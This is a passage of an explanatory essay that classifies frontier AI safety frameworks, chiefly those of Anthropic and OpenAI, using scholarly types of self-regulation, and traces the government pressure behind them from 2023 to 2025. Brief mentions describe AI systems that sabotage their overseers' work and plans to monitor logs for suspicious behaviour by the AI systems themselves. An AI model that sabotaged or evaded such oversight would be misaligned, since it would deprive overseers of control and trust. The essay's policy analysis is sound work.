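# Types of self-regulation and where frontier AI safety frameworks fall among them

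## What a frontier AI safety framework is and what it means to call it self-regulation

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy an AI company writes for itself that states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The frameworks cover risks of very large-scale harm, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, automates attacks on computer systems, or sabotages the work of the people overseeing it. Companies mostly handle offensive content, privacy and other everyday problems in separate policies.

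Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, that version set out the safeguards each level of capability would need, and Anthropic promised to pause development if they were not ready in time. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. More companies published frameworks after governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul later that month. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025.

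Rules like frontier AI safety frameworks are usually called self-regulation, and the term fits in the sense that the companies wrote them. But scholars of regulation use it for very different arrangements, and laws in the European Union and California now refer to the frameworks, so the label is less informative than it seems.

### What a framework contains

Most of the documents are based on an if-then rule: if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have safeguards of a certain strength.

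The "if" is a capability threshold, something a model might be able to do that the developer considers dangerous enough to call for a response. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) groups its thresholds into three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

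Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers may ask the model laboratory troubleshooting questions, have it attack a simulated computer network, or measure how much better novices do with its help. A model can fail a test that it would have passed with better prompting, so testers also try to draw out its best performance, which developers call elicitation. Not every developer names its tests in advance. Anthropic says the field moves too fast for that, and instead commits to arguing from whatever evidence it has.

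The "then" is a set of safeguards to keep users from misusing the model and thieves from copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic promises classifiers (smaller programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security controls.

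The rest of a framework sets out who makes decisions. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, approve it and make the final decision on whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. The board and the Trust must give their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the danger anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The company then publishes the new text with a list of changes.

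### One threshold, from evidence to action

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for "automated R&D", and the case shows how the parts of a framework work together. The danger is indirect, because a model that does AI research well could speed up the development of its successors, and the other dangerous capabilities might then arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

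Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). In the second, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic compares this pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

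In this test, doubling progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Because gains compound, two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress is one with an 81-fold gain. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

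No single test can settle whether this has happened, so the evidence consists of trends and estimates, which people read differently. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that follows the company's filings, reports that by METR's calculation the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the researchers involved on both sides still leaned toward "not crossed".

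On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing also omits which future models Anthropic has in mind and how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

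What does the company now have to do? Under the policy it plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or by the AI systems themselves;
- assess its models systematically for harmful tendencies;
- build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its reward programs do;
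- report on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside expert reviewing the report.

Nothing on the list stops training or release. Anthropic promises delay only in particular competitive situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and even then only until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also publishes much stricter recommendations for any developer at this threshold, including controls that even the company's own chief executive could not get around, but writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It sets many of the detailed goals for its own plans in a separate roadmap, and describes them as public targets on which it will grade itself rather than hard commitments. The phrase "required action" therefore slightly overstates the obligation.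 According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it made the declaration.

### The three tasks of regulation

Anthropic defined the doubling, measured it, judged whether it had occurred and chose the consequences, while METR could only comment. When the state regulates, several bodies usually share this work. *Decentring Regulation* (2001), by the legal scholar Julia Black, collects many definitions of regulation. A standard one divides it into three tasks: making rules, monitoring whether people follow them, and enforcing them. People usually assume that government performs all three. With drinking water, for instance, a ministry sets the limit on lead, inspectors take samples, and an agency or a court fines suppliers that exceed the limit.

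When a firm regulates itself, it sets the rules and can also rewrite them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The ninth clarified that the automated-R&D threshold is not met if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown with other causes, so that overall progress stays level. OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra is a clearer example, because the company was rewriting its rules while assessing its own model against them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported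 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, a step that requires stronger safeguards. None of this shows bad faith. New evidence is a good reason to revise a rule, and the new monitoring took about 20% extra computing by Constantin's account.

The firm also does the monitoring, though outsiders may take part. Anthropic's employees test the models, and any of them can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Outsiders also work on the firm's terms. For example, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's published review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

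The third task, acting on breaches, is where self-regulation by a single firm looks least like ordinary regulation. Anthropic commits to investigating reports, taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and informing its board, and it may also tell the public about a serious case. The policy sets no penalty, and it is hard to see what penalty a company could usefully impose on itself. In the policy's first year, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the company finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had ended, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, reasoning that rushed tests were worse. That reasoning may well be right, and the company disclosed the lapse voluntarily, but the same company wrote the rule, broke it, found the breach, excused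 it and relaxed the rule.

### Whose "self"?

In much of the literature, that last sentence would not describe self-regulation. Black separates two main senses of the term. In collective self-regulation, a group governs its members, as when a professional association writes a code of conduct for doctors or lawyers and disciplines those who break it. In what she calls intra-firm regulation, a single organization designs and runs a system of rules for itself. The "self" in the collective sense is an industry or profession whose members answer to each other, whereas a single firm has no fellow members to answer to.

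Safety frameworks are single-firm self-regulation. Each developer writes its own thresholds, and no association of developers can discipline a member for missing them. (Black also mentions firms that unilaterally adopt a standard of conduct, and treats this as distinct from running a regulatory system inside the firm. A framework does both: the thresholds are a standard that the developer adopts, while the approvals, reports and investigations are the internal system.)

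Scholars built most of their classifications for groups, which makes them harder to apply to a single developer. Black's division into voluntary, coerced, mandated and sanctioned self-regulation describes how a group stands toward government. It carries over to a single firm fairly well, since a government can threaten one company with regulation, require it to write rules or approve the rules it writes, much as it can with an association. Peer pressure does not carry over. Members of an association lose when one of them cheats, so they have a reason to watch each other, and the association gives them a way to act. A single developer has rivals instead, and competition with them pushes it toward weaker protections. Anthropic says it separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry for this reason, because if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the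 weakest protections set the pace. It would prefer that third parties govern all the relevant developers, which would no longer be single-firm self-regulation.

The word "self" can also mislead in the opposite direction because, as Black points out, an organization is many people. For a dealer in an investment bank, self-regulation comes from compliance officers and internal auditors, who are "others" to him even though they work for the same bank. A Responsible Scaling Officer who can refuse a release is likewise an "other" to the team that built the model. Whether a framework restrains anyone therefore depends partly on how independent such people are inside the company, and the frameworks give little detail about this. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of the twelve companies, Anthropic, described an executive risk officer in detail, and that seven received no credit for involving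 internal auditors.

### What depends on the classification

The type of regulation determines who holds each of the three tasks. If a framework is purely the company's own, its board can drop a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient and risk only the company's reputation. If a public body has to approve the text, the company needs that body's consent to make the change. An outsider who catches a company breaking a purely private rule can publicize the breach but do little more, unless the company's statements misled consumers or investors. If a law requires the company to follow its own framework, an agency can take the company to court. These powers also affect whether the public can read the text as a duty the company owes them or only as a forecast of what it intends. Black adds that the label has political effects. Calling an activity "regulation" leads people to demand that whoever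 does it be accountable, while a government that relies on self-regulation often seems not to take the problem seriously.

For now, many frameworks are worded in ways that would make them hard to enforce even if they were binding. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The highest score was 34% and the median 18%. These criteria are strict for such a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. The study also found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, which makes it difficult for outsiders to establish that a company has broken a commitment.

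A company can have one set of safety rules that a government can hold it to and another that it remains free to change. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices align with Californian and European law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from the policy or go beyond it.

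## How scholars classify self-regulation

Scholars were separating voluntary rules from legally required ones long before AI companies began to keep a different document for each. They were writing about doctors, stockbrokers and chemical manufacturers, and they did not all draw the lines in the same place. The term "self-regulation" has no agreed meaning either. Black quotes a Canadian government guide according to which "there is nothing voluntary about self regulation", because in Canadian debates the term means the power that government delegates to the professions. The Australian government's guide used it for rules that an industry writes and enforces entirely by itself. Britain's National Consumer Council used it more broadly, for any case where industry had a say in the rules. That included much delegated legislation, which is law that ministers or agencies make under powers from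 parliament.

Because scholars use the term so loosely, it is more useful to ask which features distinguish one arrangement from another than whether each one counts as self-regulation.

### Black's four types

The four types by which Black sorts a group's relations with government date from 1996, and she restated them in *Decentring Regulation*.

In mandated self-regulation, government requires or designates a group to write and enforce rules within a broad framework that government sets. Canada's law societies and colleges of physicians are examples. *The Privatization of Regulation* (Priest, 1997–98) describes how such bodies work. A statute creates the body and gives it its powers. The body writes the rules, and its own committees, sometimes with a few lay people to represent the public, judge complaints against members. It can fine members, order them to put things right, or expel them.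 Anyone who wants the professional title may have to belong, so expelled members can lose it.

In sanctioned self-regulation, the group writes the rules and government approves, or "sanctions," them. Stock exchanges such as Toronto's and New York's fit this type. An exchange writes rules for its members, and a public supervisor usually approves them or lets them stand. Cases against members go first to the exchange's discipline committee, then to the supervisor, and ultimately to the courts. Penalties include fines and expulsion, and the supervisor may also be able to prosecute.

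In coerced self-regulation, an industry writes and imposes its own rules only because government threatens to legislate. Responsible Care, a safety program for chemical companies, is a fairly close example. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association developed it, and producers in 39 other countries have since adopted it. Every member of the association must follow the program's guiding principles and six codes of practice, which cover subjects from research to hazardous waste. Chief executives meet in six regional groups, where they exchange methods and press each other to improve. The association can expel a company, but it had never done so when Priest was writing, although the authorities had prosecuted participating companies for environmental violations. One company had left to avoid the requirements.

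Priest thinks that government might have added regulation if the chemical industry had offered no credible program. Some observers also give the program part of the credit for Canada's pollution reporting scheme being less intrusive than the American one. But the companies also wanted to repair a very poor public image (Americans rated chemical producers only slightly above tobacco manufacturers), so it is hard to argue that they acted only because of the threat of regulation. Mixed motives like these are a problem for any classification by motive.

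Voluntary self-regulation involves no government, directly or indirectly. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, gives diamond traders as an example. Their rules are the customs of the trade. The group is small and its members deal with each other repeatedly and face to face, so they check compliance themselves. The penalty in such groups is ostracism.

An arrangement can belong to more than one of these types because each label describes a different feature. "Mandated" refers to whether the rules are required, "sanctioned" to who gives them final approval, and "coerced" to why the industry adopted them. Canadian professional bodies are mandated, and many are also sanctioned because the Cabinet often has to approve their rules.

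The four types also leave a gap. If government encourages an industry to write a code without threatening, requiring or approving anything, the code is not voluntary on Black's definition, because government was indirectly involved, but it does not fit the other types either. Canadian privacy codes of the 1980s and 1990s came close to this. A parliamentary committee had recommended extending the country's Privacy Act to federally regulated companies, but the government chose voluntary standards instead, and the bankers' association and others responded by writing codes. The government's role could be called encouragement or a mild threat.

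Black suggests further labels for self-regulation that involves outsiders. In "verified" self-regulation, third parties such as auditors or campaign groups monitor compliance. In "accredited" self-regulation, another non-governmental body, such as a standards council, accredits both the rules and compliance with them. These labels supplement the four types. Canada's 1996 forestry code, for instance, is voluntary. Forest companies paid the Canadian Standards Association to write it, and the association invited about 450 outside organizations to comment. Third-party auditors check each company at the company's expense, which makes the code verified. The Standards Council of Canada approved the code, which comes close to accreditation.

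### Where other schemes draw the line

The Australian guide sorts rules by their legal status. Black summarizes its four grades:

- Self-regulation: industry writes the rules and is solely responsible for enforcing them.
- Quasi-regulation: the rules have no legal force but carry a government "halo". Examples are codes that government endorses, guidance notes from agencies, agreements between government and industry, and national accreditation schemes.
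- Co-regulation: legislation stands behind the industry's rules. Parliament may delegate the power to make and enforce a code, expect industry to have a code while keeping the power to impose one, or set minimum standards that industry can improve on.
- Explicit government regulation: government itself makes the rules as law.

A document's grade depends little on who wrote it. An agency's guidance note is quasi-regulation even though the state wrote it, because it is not legally binding. A document's title does not show its grade either. Industry codes of conduct appear in all four grades, as Terry (2022) points out in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, and "code of conduct" has no settled legal meaning. Similarly, a company could give the title "safety framework" to a purely private policy or to a document that a statute requires it to publish.

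Ogus places each arrangement on two separate spectrums, one for independence from government and one for legal force, which the Australian grades combine. Rules at one end of the independence spectrum are private to a firm or group, while rules at the other end need the approval of a minister or an independent public authority. In between, representatives of the public take part in decisions but cannot determine them.

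The spectrum of legal force has more steps. Some rules are binding, and breaching them brings penalties under public or private law. Others apply by presumption, meaning that a firm that departs from the code is at fault unless it can show that it met the regulatory goal another way. Some norms are enforced by a group through non-legal means, such as ostracism, and the weakest standards are purely voluntary. The two spectra together separate cases that look alike in Black's scheme. Diamond traders and Gap, the clothing company that wrote its own ethical guidelines for suppliers, are both independent of government. But a trader who cheats may lose his livelihood, while Gap can choose not to enforce its guidelines.

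Ogus also distinguishes, on economic grounds, between private order that arises spontaneously and powers that the state delegates. Delegation normally gives a group a legal monopoly over who may supply a service, which it can use to keep competitors out. A group without such powers has to make membership beneficial enough that its members stay.

Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, classifies regulation by who does it. Government, business and civil society can regulate alone or in combination, which gives seven types. He treats almost everything else, including whether the rules are binding, as secondary. He also faults the European Union's definitions of self- and co-regulation for grouping businesses with civil society organizations, whose interests often differ. He keeps his three categories of actor deliberately coarse, except that he separates self-regulation by a whole industry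 from self-regulation by a single firm because the two function differently.

Gunningham and Rees (1997) studied industry-wide self-regulation, partly because economists, who tend to study individuals rather than groups, had largely ignored it. AI developers' self-regulation is the single-firm kind, and Black's survey describes a tradition of using "mandated" for rules inside one firm. Priest calls this "firm-defined regulation" and gives the US mine safety law of 1977 and Canada's Railway Safety Act as examples. Under this type of regulation, the law requires companies to set up their own systems of rules, often firm by firm, and government may have to approve them. The company disciplines its own staff first, and government can then fine the company. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar model, enforced self-regulation.

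### Meta-regulation

The schemes so far mostly describe the people who write the rules, whereas "meta-regulation" describes what government does to get the rules written. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines it as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations, and lists "management-based regulation" and "regulation of self-regulation" as other names for it. Under the mine safety law, the same arrangement is meta-regulation by the government and mandated self-regulation by the mining company.

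Some scholars treat self-regulation and meta-regulation as separate approaches rather than two sides of one thing. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) describes them as two alternatives to traditional regulation, both lying between full discretion for business and government control. This makes sense if "self-regulation" means only what firms do on their own initiative, since a company that adopts safety rules unprompted regulates itself without anyone meta-regulating it.

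One reason for governments to require each firm to study its own risks and write down its response is that firms usually know their own operations better than officials do. Scott (2010) argues that taking problems of knowledge seriously shifts the central concern of regulation from control to learning. Requiring this written analysis is one way for government to learn what firms know.

The word "deliberate" in Coglianese's definition also excludes some cases. He reviews a book that uses a long case study of Australian electricity reform to criticize meta-regulation, and objects that the case is not an example of it. The regulators there were passive, defensive and weak, which he calls abdication. If a government lets an industry write its own rules out of indecision, the firms may be regulating themselves, but the government has not chosen a method of regulating them.

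### One agreement, two labels

An Australian case shows how competent people can classify the same facts differently. Three internet providers, Telstra, Optus and Primus, agreed to block a list of web addresses that carried child abuse material. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, a government agency, compiled and maintained the list. At the time, the government was proposing to make filtering mandatory for internet providers.

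The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* gives this agreement as its example of quasi-regulation, which it defines as government influencing businesses to comply by means other than explicit regulation. In Black's scheme the agreement is coerced self-regulation, because the companies acted while facing a legislative proposal. The two labels are compatible because the commission's describes the agreement's legal status and Black's describes what brought it about.

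Suppose parliament had then passed an act letting the agency impose filtering if the companies failed to do it. The companies would still have been blocking the same addresses, but the Australian label would have changed to co-regulation, because legislation would now back the agreement. Black's label would have stayed the same, because she also counts self-regulation under threat of backstop powers as coerced (and notes that some people call that type "co-regulation").

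Neither label fits perfectly. In Black's definition the industry formulates the rules, but here a public agency chose the addresses. Black suggests that deals between government and particular firms might be better treated as a separate technique, "bilateral regulation", than as a type of self-regulation.

The table applies three of the schemes to the same arrangements. Priest and the commission classified some of the arrangements themselves, and the other entries follow from the schemes' definitions.

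| Arrangement | Black | Australian grades | Priest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian law societies | Mandated, often also sanctioned | Co-regulation | Statutory self-regulation |
| Stock exchanges | Sanctioned | Co-regulation | Supervised self-regulation |
| Responsible Care | Coerced, at least in part | Self-regulation | Voluntary code |
| Internet filtering agreement | Coerced | Quasi-regulation | No close match |
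| Diamond traders | Voluntary | Self-regulation | No close match |

### Does pure self-regulation exist?

All of these schemes face the objection that their end points do not exist in practice. Sinclair (1997), in *Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control*, argues that most real options for environmental policy lie between "strict" command and control, meaning government orders backed by penalties, and "pure" self-regulation. Debate that posed a choice between the two had therefore set up a false dichotomy.

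A more radical version of the objection holds that neither pure self-regulation nor pure command and control exists anywhere. British newspapers, often cited as an extreme case of self-regulation because they had their own complaints commission and code, were always subject to strict defamation laws. The Human Rights Act 1998 also required judges to pay particular regard to any relevant privacy code, including the newspapers' own, when deciding whether to restrict publication. At the other extreme, inspectors who supposedly issue commands spend much of their time negotiating, and they enforce rules selectively to get reasonable results. Black agrees about this extreme and calls "command and control" more a caricature than an accurate description.

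If the objection holds, the voluntary type may have no examples. Even diamond traders are subject to ordinary property law, which determines who owns the stones.

One good reply is that a type can be useful even if no case matches it exactly. Sociologists, following Max Weber, call such a deliberately simplified model an ideal type and use it to measure how far, and in what respect, a real case departs from it. Describing the old British press system as "self-regulation, except that judges had to take the industry's code into account" is informative, but it requires an idea of self-regulation without the exception. The other good reply is to be strict about which rules one is classifying. Defamation law applied to newspapers, but it did not determine who wrote the press code or who handled complaints under it. Similarly, diamond traders' customs can be voluntary even though the state protects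 their property.

These replies justify keeping the types, but not placing them on a single line from "self" to "state". Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, split government intervention into prescription, the extent to which outsiders decide what a firm must do, and coercion, the extent to which they put negative pressure on it. An environmental tax is highly coercive because the firm can hardly avoid the price, but it prescribes very little because the firm may either pay or find its own way to pollute less. Industry self-regulation is often the reverse, since it can set detailed rules for firms with little outside enforcement. Ranking the tax and self-regulation by amount of intervention requires deciding how much weight to give prescription and coercion, which the facts do not settle.

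Priest's own ranking shows the difficulty of ordering types of self-regulation by government involvement. From least to most involvement, her five models are voluntary codes, statutory self-regulation, firm-defined regulation, supervised self-regulation and regulatory self-management. Under regulatory self-management, which Ontario was trying out with car dealers and cemeteries, government writes the rules and an industry organization runs the program, perhaps including prosecutions. Under firm-defined regulation, companies write the rules and government imposes the fines. Regulatory self-management ranks above firm-defined regulation if writing the rules matters most, but the order could be reversed if punishing breaches matters most.

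It is better to record the features separately. Sinclair does this with "regulatory variables" that policymakers can adjust, including the degrees of compulsion and flexibility and how much input industry has in the design. Priest describes her models by ten characteristics, including the source of power, who makes the rules, who judges disputes, what sanctions exist and who has to join. The tasks of regulation can also be split among different bodies. *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science* (Thomann, 2017) uses the term "regulation as governance" for a version in which the state sets the rules and delegates much of the work of implementing and monitoring them.

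### The classification questions

The eight questions below are a synthesis that none of these scholars proposed, and someone else could reasonably have chosen a slightly different set. The list includes each question because at least one of the schemes depends on the answer.

1. **Does law require the rules to exist?** This is what makes self-regulation mandated. A law that merely mentions a firm's rules, or rewards firms that have them, does not require them.
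2. **Who writes them?** It may be a firm, an association, a public agency or a mixture. Consultation does not count as authorship, or nearly every statute would qualify as self-regulation, which is where the National Consumer Council was heading.
3. **Must a public body ratify them?** Ratification means the power to approve the rules or send them back. An agency that only receives a copy has no such power. An agency that can disapprove has some, but a rule may then take effect because nobody got round to reading it.
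4. **Does law set a floor on content?** A law can require a document and leave its contents entirely to the author, or it can say what the document must cover and how strict it must be.
5. **Who checks?** The firm itself, its competitors, hired auditors, campaign groups and government inspectors are all possibilities, and several may share the work. Outside checking is what makes self-regulation verified.
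6. **Who punishes a breach, and how?** Punishments include bad publicity, expulsion, fines and prosecution. This is close to Ogus's spectrum of legal force.
7. **Did government pressure produce them?** This separates coerced from voluntary self-regulation.
8. **Do they bind one firm or a group?** Steurer and Black both separate these cases.

Some of the types follow directly from the answers. Self-regulation is voluntary if law neither requires the rules nor sets a floor, no public body ratifies them, and there was no government pressure. It is coerced if there was government pressure but the other answers are the same. In enforced self-regulation, law requires the rules, a single firm writes them for itself, a public body ratifies them, and government can punish breaches. Co-regulation is harder to pin down, but law has to set goals or a floor, and public authorities have to keep some backstop.

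Quasi-regulation fits the eight questions least well. Government endorsement is weaker than ratification, and a minister's praise is weaker than pressure, so an endorsed code could get the same answers as a purely private one. In such cases, one also has to note the endorsement.

Two arrangements from Priest's survey, both of which people call self-regulation, get quite different answers:

| Question | Responsible Care | Firm-defined regulation (mine and railway safety) |
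|---|---|---|
| Does law require the rules? | No | Yes |
| Who writes them? | The industry association | Usually each firm |
| Must a public body ratify them? | No | Sometimes |
| Does law set a floor? | Not for the codes, though environmental law still applies | Depends on the statute; the offences in legislation still apply |
| Who checks? | Largely fellow members | The firm, with government monitoring |
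| Who punishes, and how? | The association, by ending membership | The firm first, then government, with fines |
| Did government pressure produce them? | Partly | Yes, through the law itself |
| One firm or a group? | A group | Usually one firm |

The classification of some programs is open to dispute. Black gives Responsible Care as an example of verified self-regulation, in which third parties monitor compliance, while Priest stresses pressure among members. National associations run the program separately, so each description could be accurate for different countries.

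Whether pressure from the state led an industry to regulate itself is the hardest question to answer with evidence. A literature review for the UK government counts both implicit and explicit threats of state regulation as pressure, and implicit threats leave few documents. The best evidence would be an official's statement, made before the industry's rules appear, that legislation will follow if industry does not act. Without such a statement, the answer has to be inferred from the timing and the firms' stated reasons, and it will often be "partly", as it is for the chemical industry.

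Pressure should also be distinguished from punishment, because government can be essential to enforcing rules it had no part in writing. American nuclear operators run a self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which became prominent after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It used education, peer pressure and increasingly stern letters to push lagging plants to improve. According to Gunningham and Sinclair, some plants did not respond, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could threaten criminal penalties or put an operator out of business. They regard the scheme as one of the most successful examples of self-regulation on record, but think it needed the threat of government enforcement, which they call "the regulatory gorilla in the closet".

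Finally, the answers to these questions can change over time, so each needs a date. In London's financial markets, members of a club at first policed each other informally. Self-regulatory organizations then took over, under detailed supervision by the Securities and Investments Board. After further scandals, a public agency, the Financial Services Authority, regulated the firms directly. Someone classifying the system in 1980 would have answered almost every question differently from someone classifying it in 2002, and both could have been right.

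## Voluntary or coerced: the frameworks before any law required them

The first period to classify runs from September 2023, when Anthropic published its policy, to August 2025, when the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models started to apply. During that time, no law required a developer to write a frontier AI safety framework, and no public body had to approve one. The frameworks were therefore neither mandated nor sanctioned self-regulation, which leaves Black's other two types, voluntary and coerced.

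Voluntary and coerced self-regulation differ only in why the rules exist. Coerced rules are a response to a threat of legislation, while voluntary rules arise without any government influence, direct or indirect. Companies and ministers nearly always used the word "voluntary", but they meant that nobody was legally obliged to take part, which is also true of coerced self-regulation.

### How strict is the test for "voluntary"?

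Direct involvement is easy to recognize because an official drafts, signs or approves the rules, but indirect involvement has no obvious limit. In May 2023, four months before the first framework, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House and said afterwards that the administration might support new legislation. If a remark like that counts as indirect involvement, no large AI company has regulated itself voluntarily since, and no industry that politicians talk about can do so.

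A narrower reading keeps the test strict but usable. Rules fail if government had a part in making them, meaning that an official requested the document, helped to write it, set a date for it or offered something in return. General political attention counts only as background, as property law does for the customs of diamond traders. On this reading, Anthropic's first policy comes close to passing, and the frameworks that other companies published in February 2025 clearly fail.

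### What governments asked for

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have internal and external testers probe their models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks, and to help users recognize AI-generated content. The commitments did not call for capability thresholds or a document tying safeguards to them. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined on September 12, when the administration said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action". Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy a week later.

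The first government request for anything like a framework came from the UK, whose technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several did so on October 27, and the government issued a companion paper on good practice in nine areas. One was "responsible capability scaling", which meant setting risk thresholds in advance and deciding what to do on reaching them. Anthropic had published the same idea under nearly the same name five weeks earlier, so the company seems to have influenced the government. OpenAI, by contrast, referred to both the July commitments and the coming summit when it announced the team that would write its Preparedness Framework.

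The next summit, in Seoul, produced the most specific request. On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Four more joined later. The signatories included American, Chinese, Korean, French, Canadian and Emirati firms, and they promised to:

- assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training and before release;
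- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not;
- publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025.

Three of the signatories already had frameworks, the latest of which Google DeepMind had published four days before the announcement. The promise added little for these three, but it committed the others to writing a framework by a deadline. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in the first half of February 2025. By that spring, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft and the company missed its own three-month target for finishing it. No government penalized the eight that had not delivered one.

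Meanwhile a California bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made the practice mandatory. It would have required developers of the largest models to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol", and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security while missing smaller models that might be as dangerous. But he agreed that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

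### Was there a threat?

A threat in Black's sense is conditional, because the industry's own rules are meant to substitute for law. Very little of what governments told AI developers was conditional in this way.

The White House commitments were explicitly an interim step toward regulation. When it announced them, the administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, and it did not offer to stop if the companies behaved well. The order, which President Biden signed three months later, required developers of the very largest models to report safety test results to the government but did not require them to have a framework. SB 1047 was not conditional either, because Wiener never proposed to withdraw it in exchange for voluntary frameworks. A company that expected such a law regardless had a reason to prepare for it, but that is different from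 writing its own rules to avoid the law.

Britain came closer to reassuring AI companies than to threatening them with regulation. Days before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the UK would not rush to regulate, although in the same speech he objected to companies "marking their own homework". The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by mid-2025 it had not introduced a bill.

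The prospect of American legislation was probably most credible in August 2024, when SB 1047 had passed both chambers in California, where many of the developers have their headquarters. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all lobbied on the bill, so they knew about it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, before the bill existed. The largest group of frameworks came in February 2025, when the bill was dead and President Trump had revoked Biden's order. At the Paris summit that month, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If fear of American legislation were the main cause, more of the frameworks should have appeared around August 2024.

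Europe is the exception. The Council of the European Union gave the AI Act its final approval on May 21, 2024, the same day as the Seoul announcement. After that, any developer selling in Europe knew that obligations for the most capable models were coming. Some of the February 2025 documents may have been early preparation for these requirements. But the law had already passed, so it was no longer a threat that developers could avert by publishing a framework.

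### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Even a credible threat makes self-regulation coerced only if it is the reason the firm acted. A small calculation shows what that takes. Suppose a company expects a law to cost it $100 million in compliance and delay. It puts the chance of the law at 30% if it does nothing and at 25% if it publishes a framework. Publishing then saves it 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, on average. In general, the threat alone justifies a framework only if

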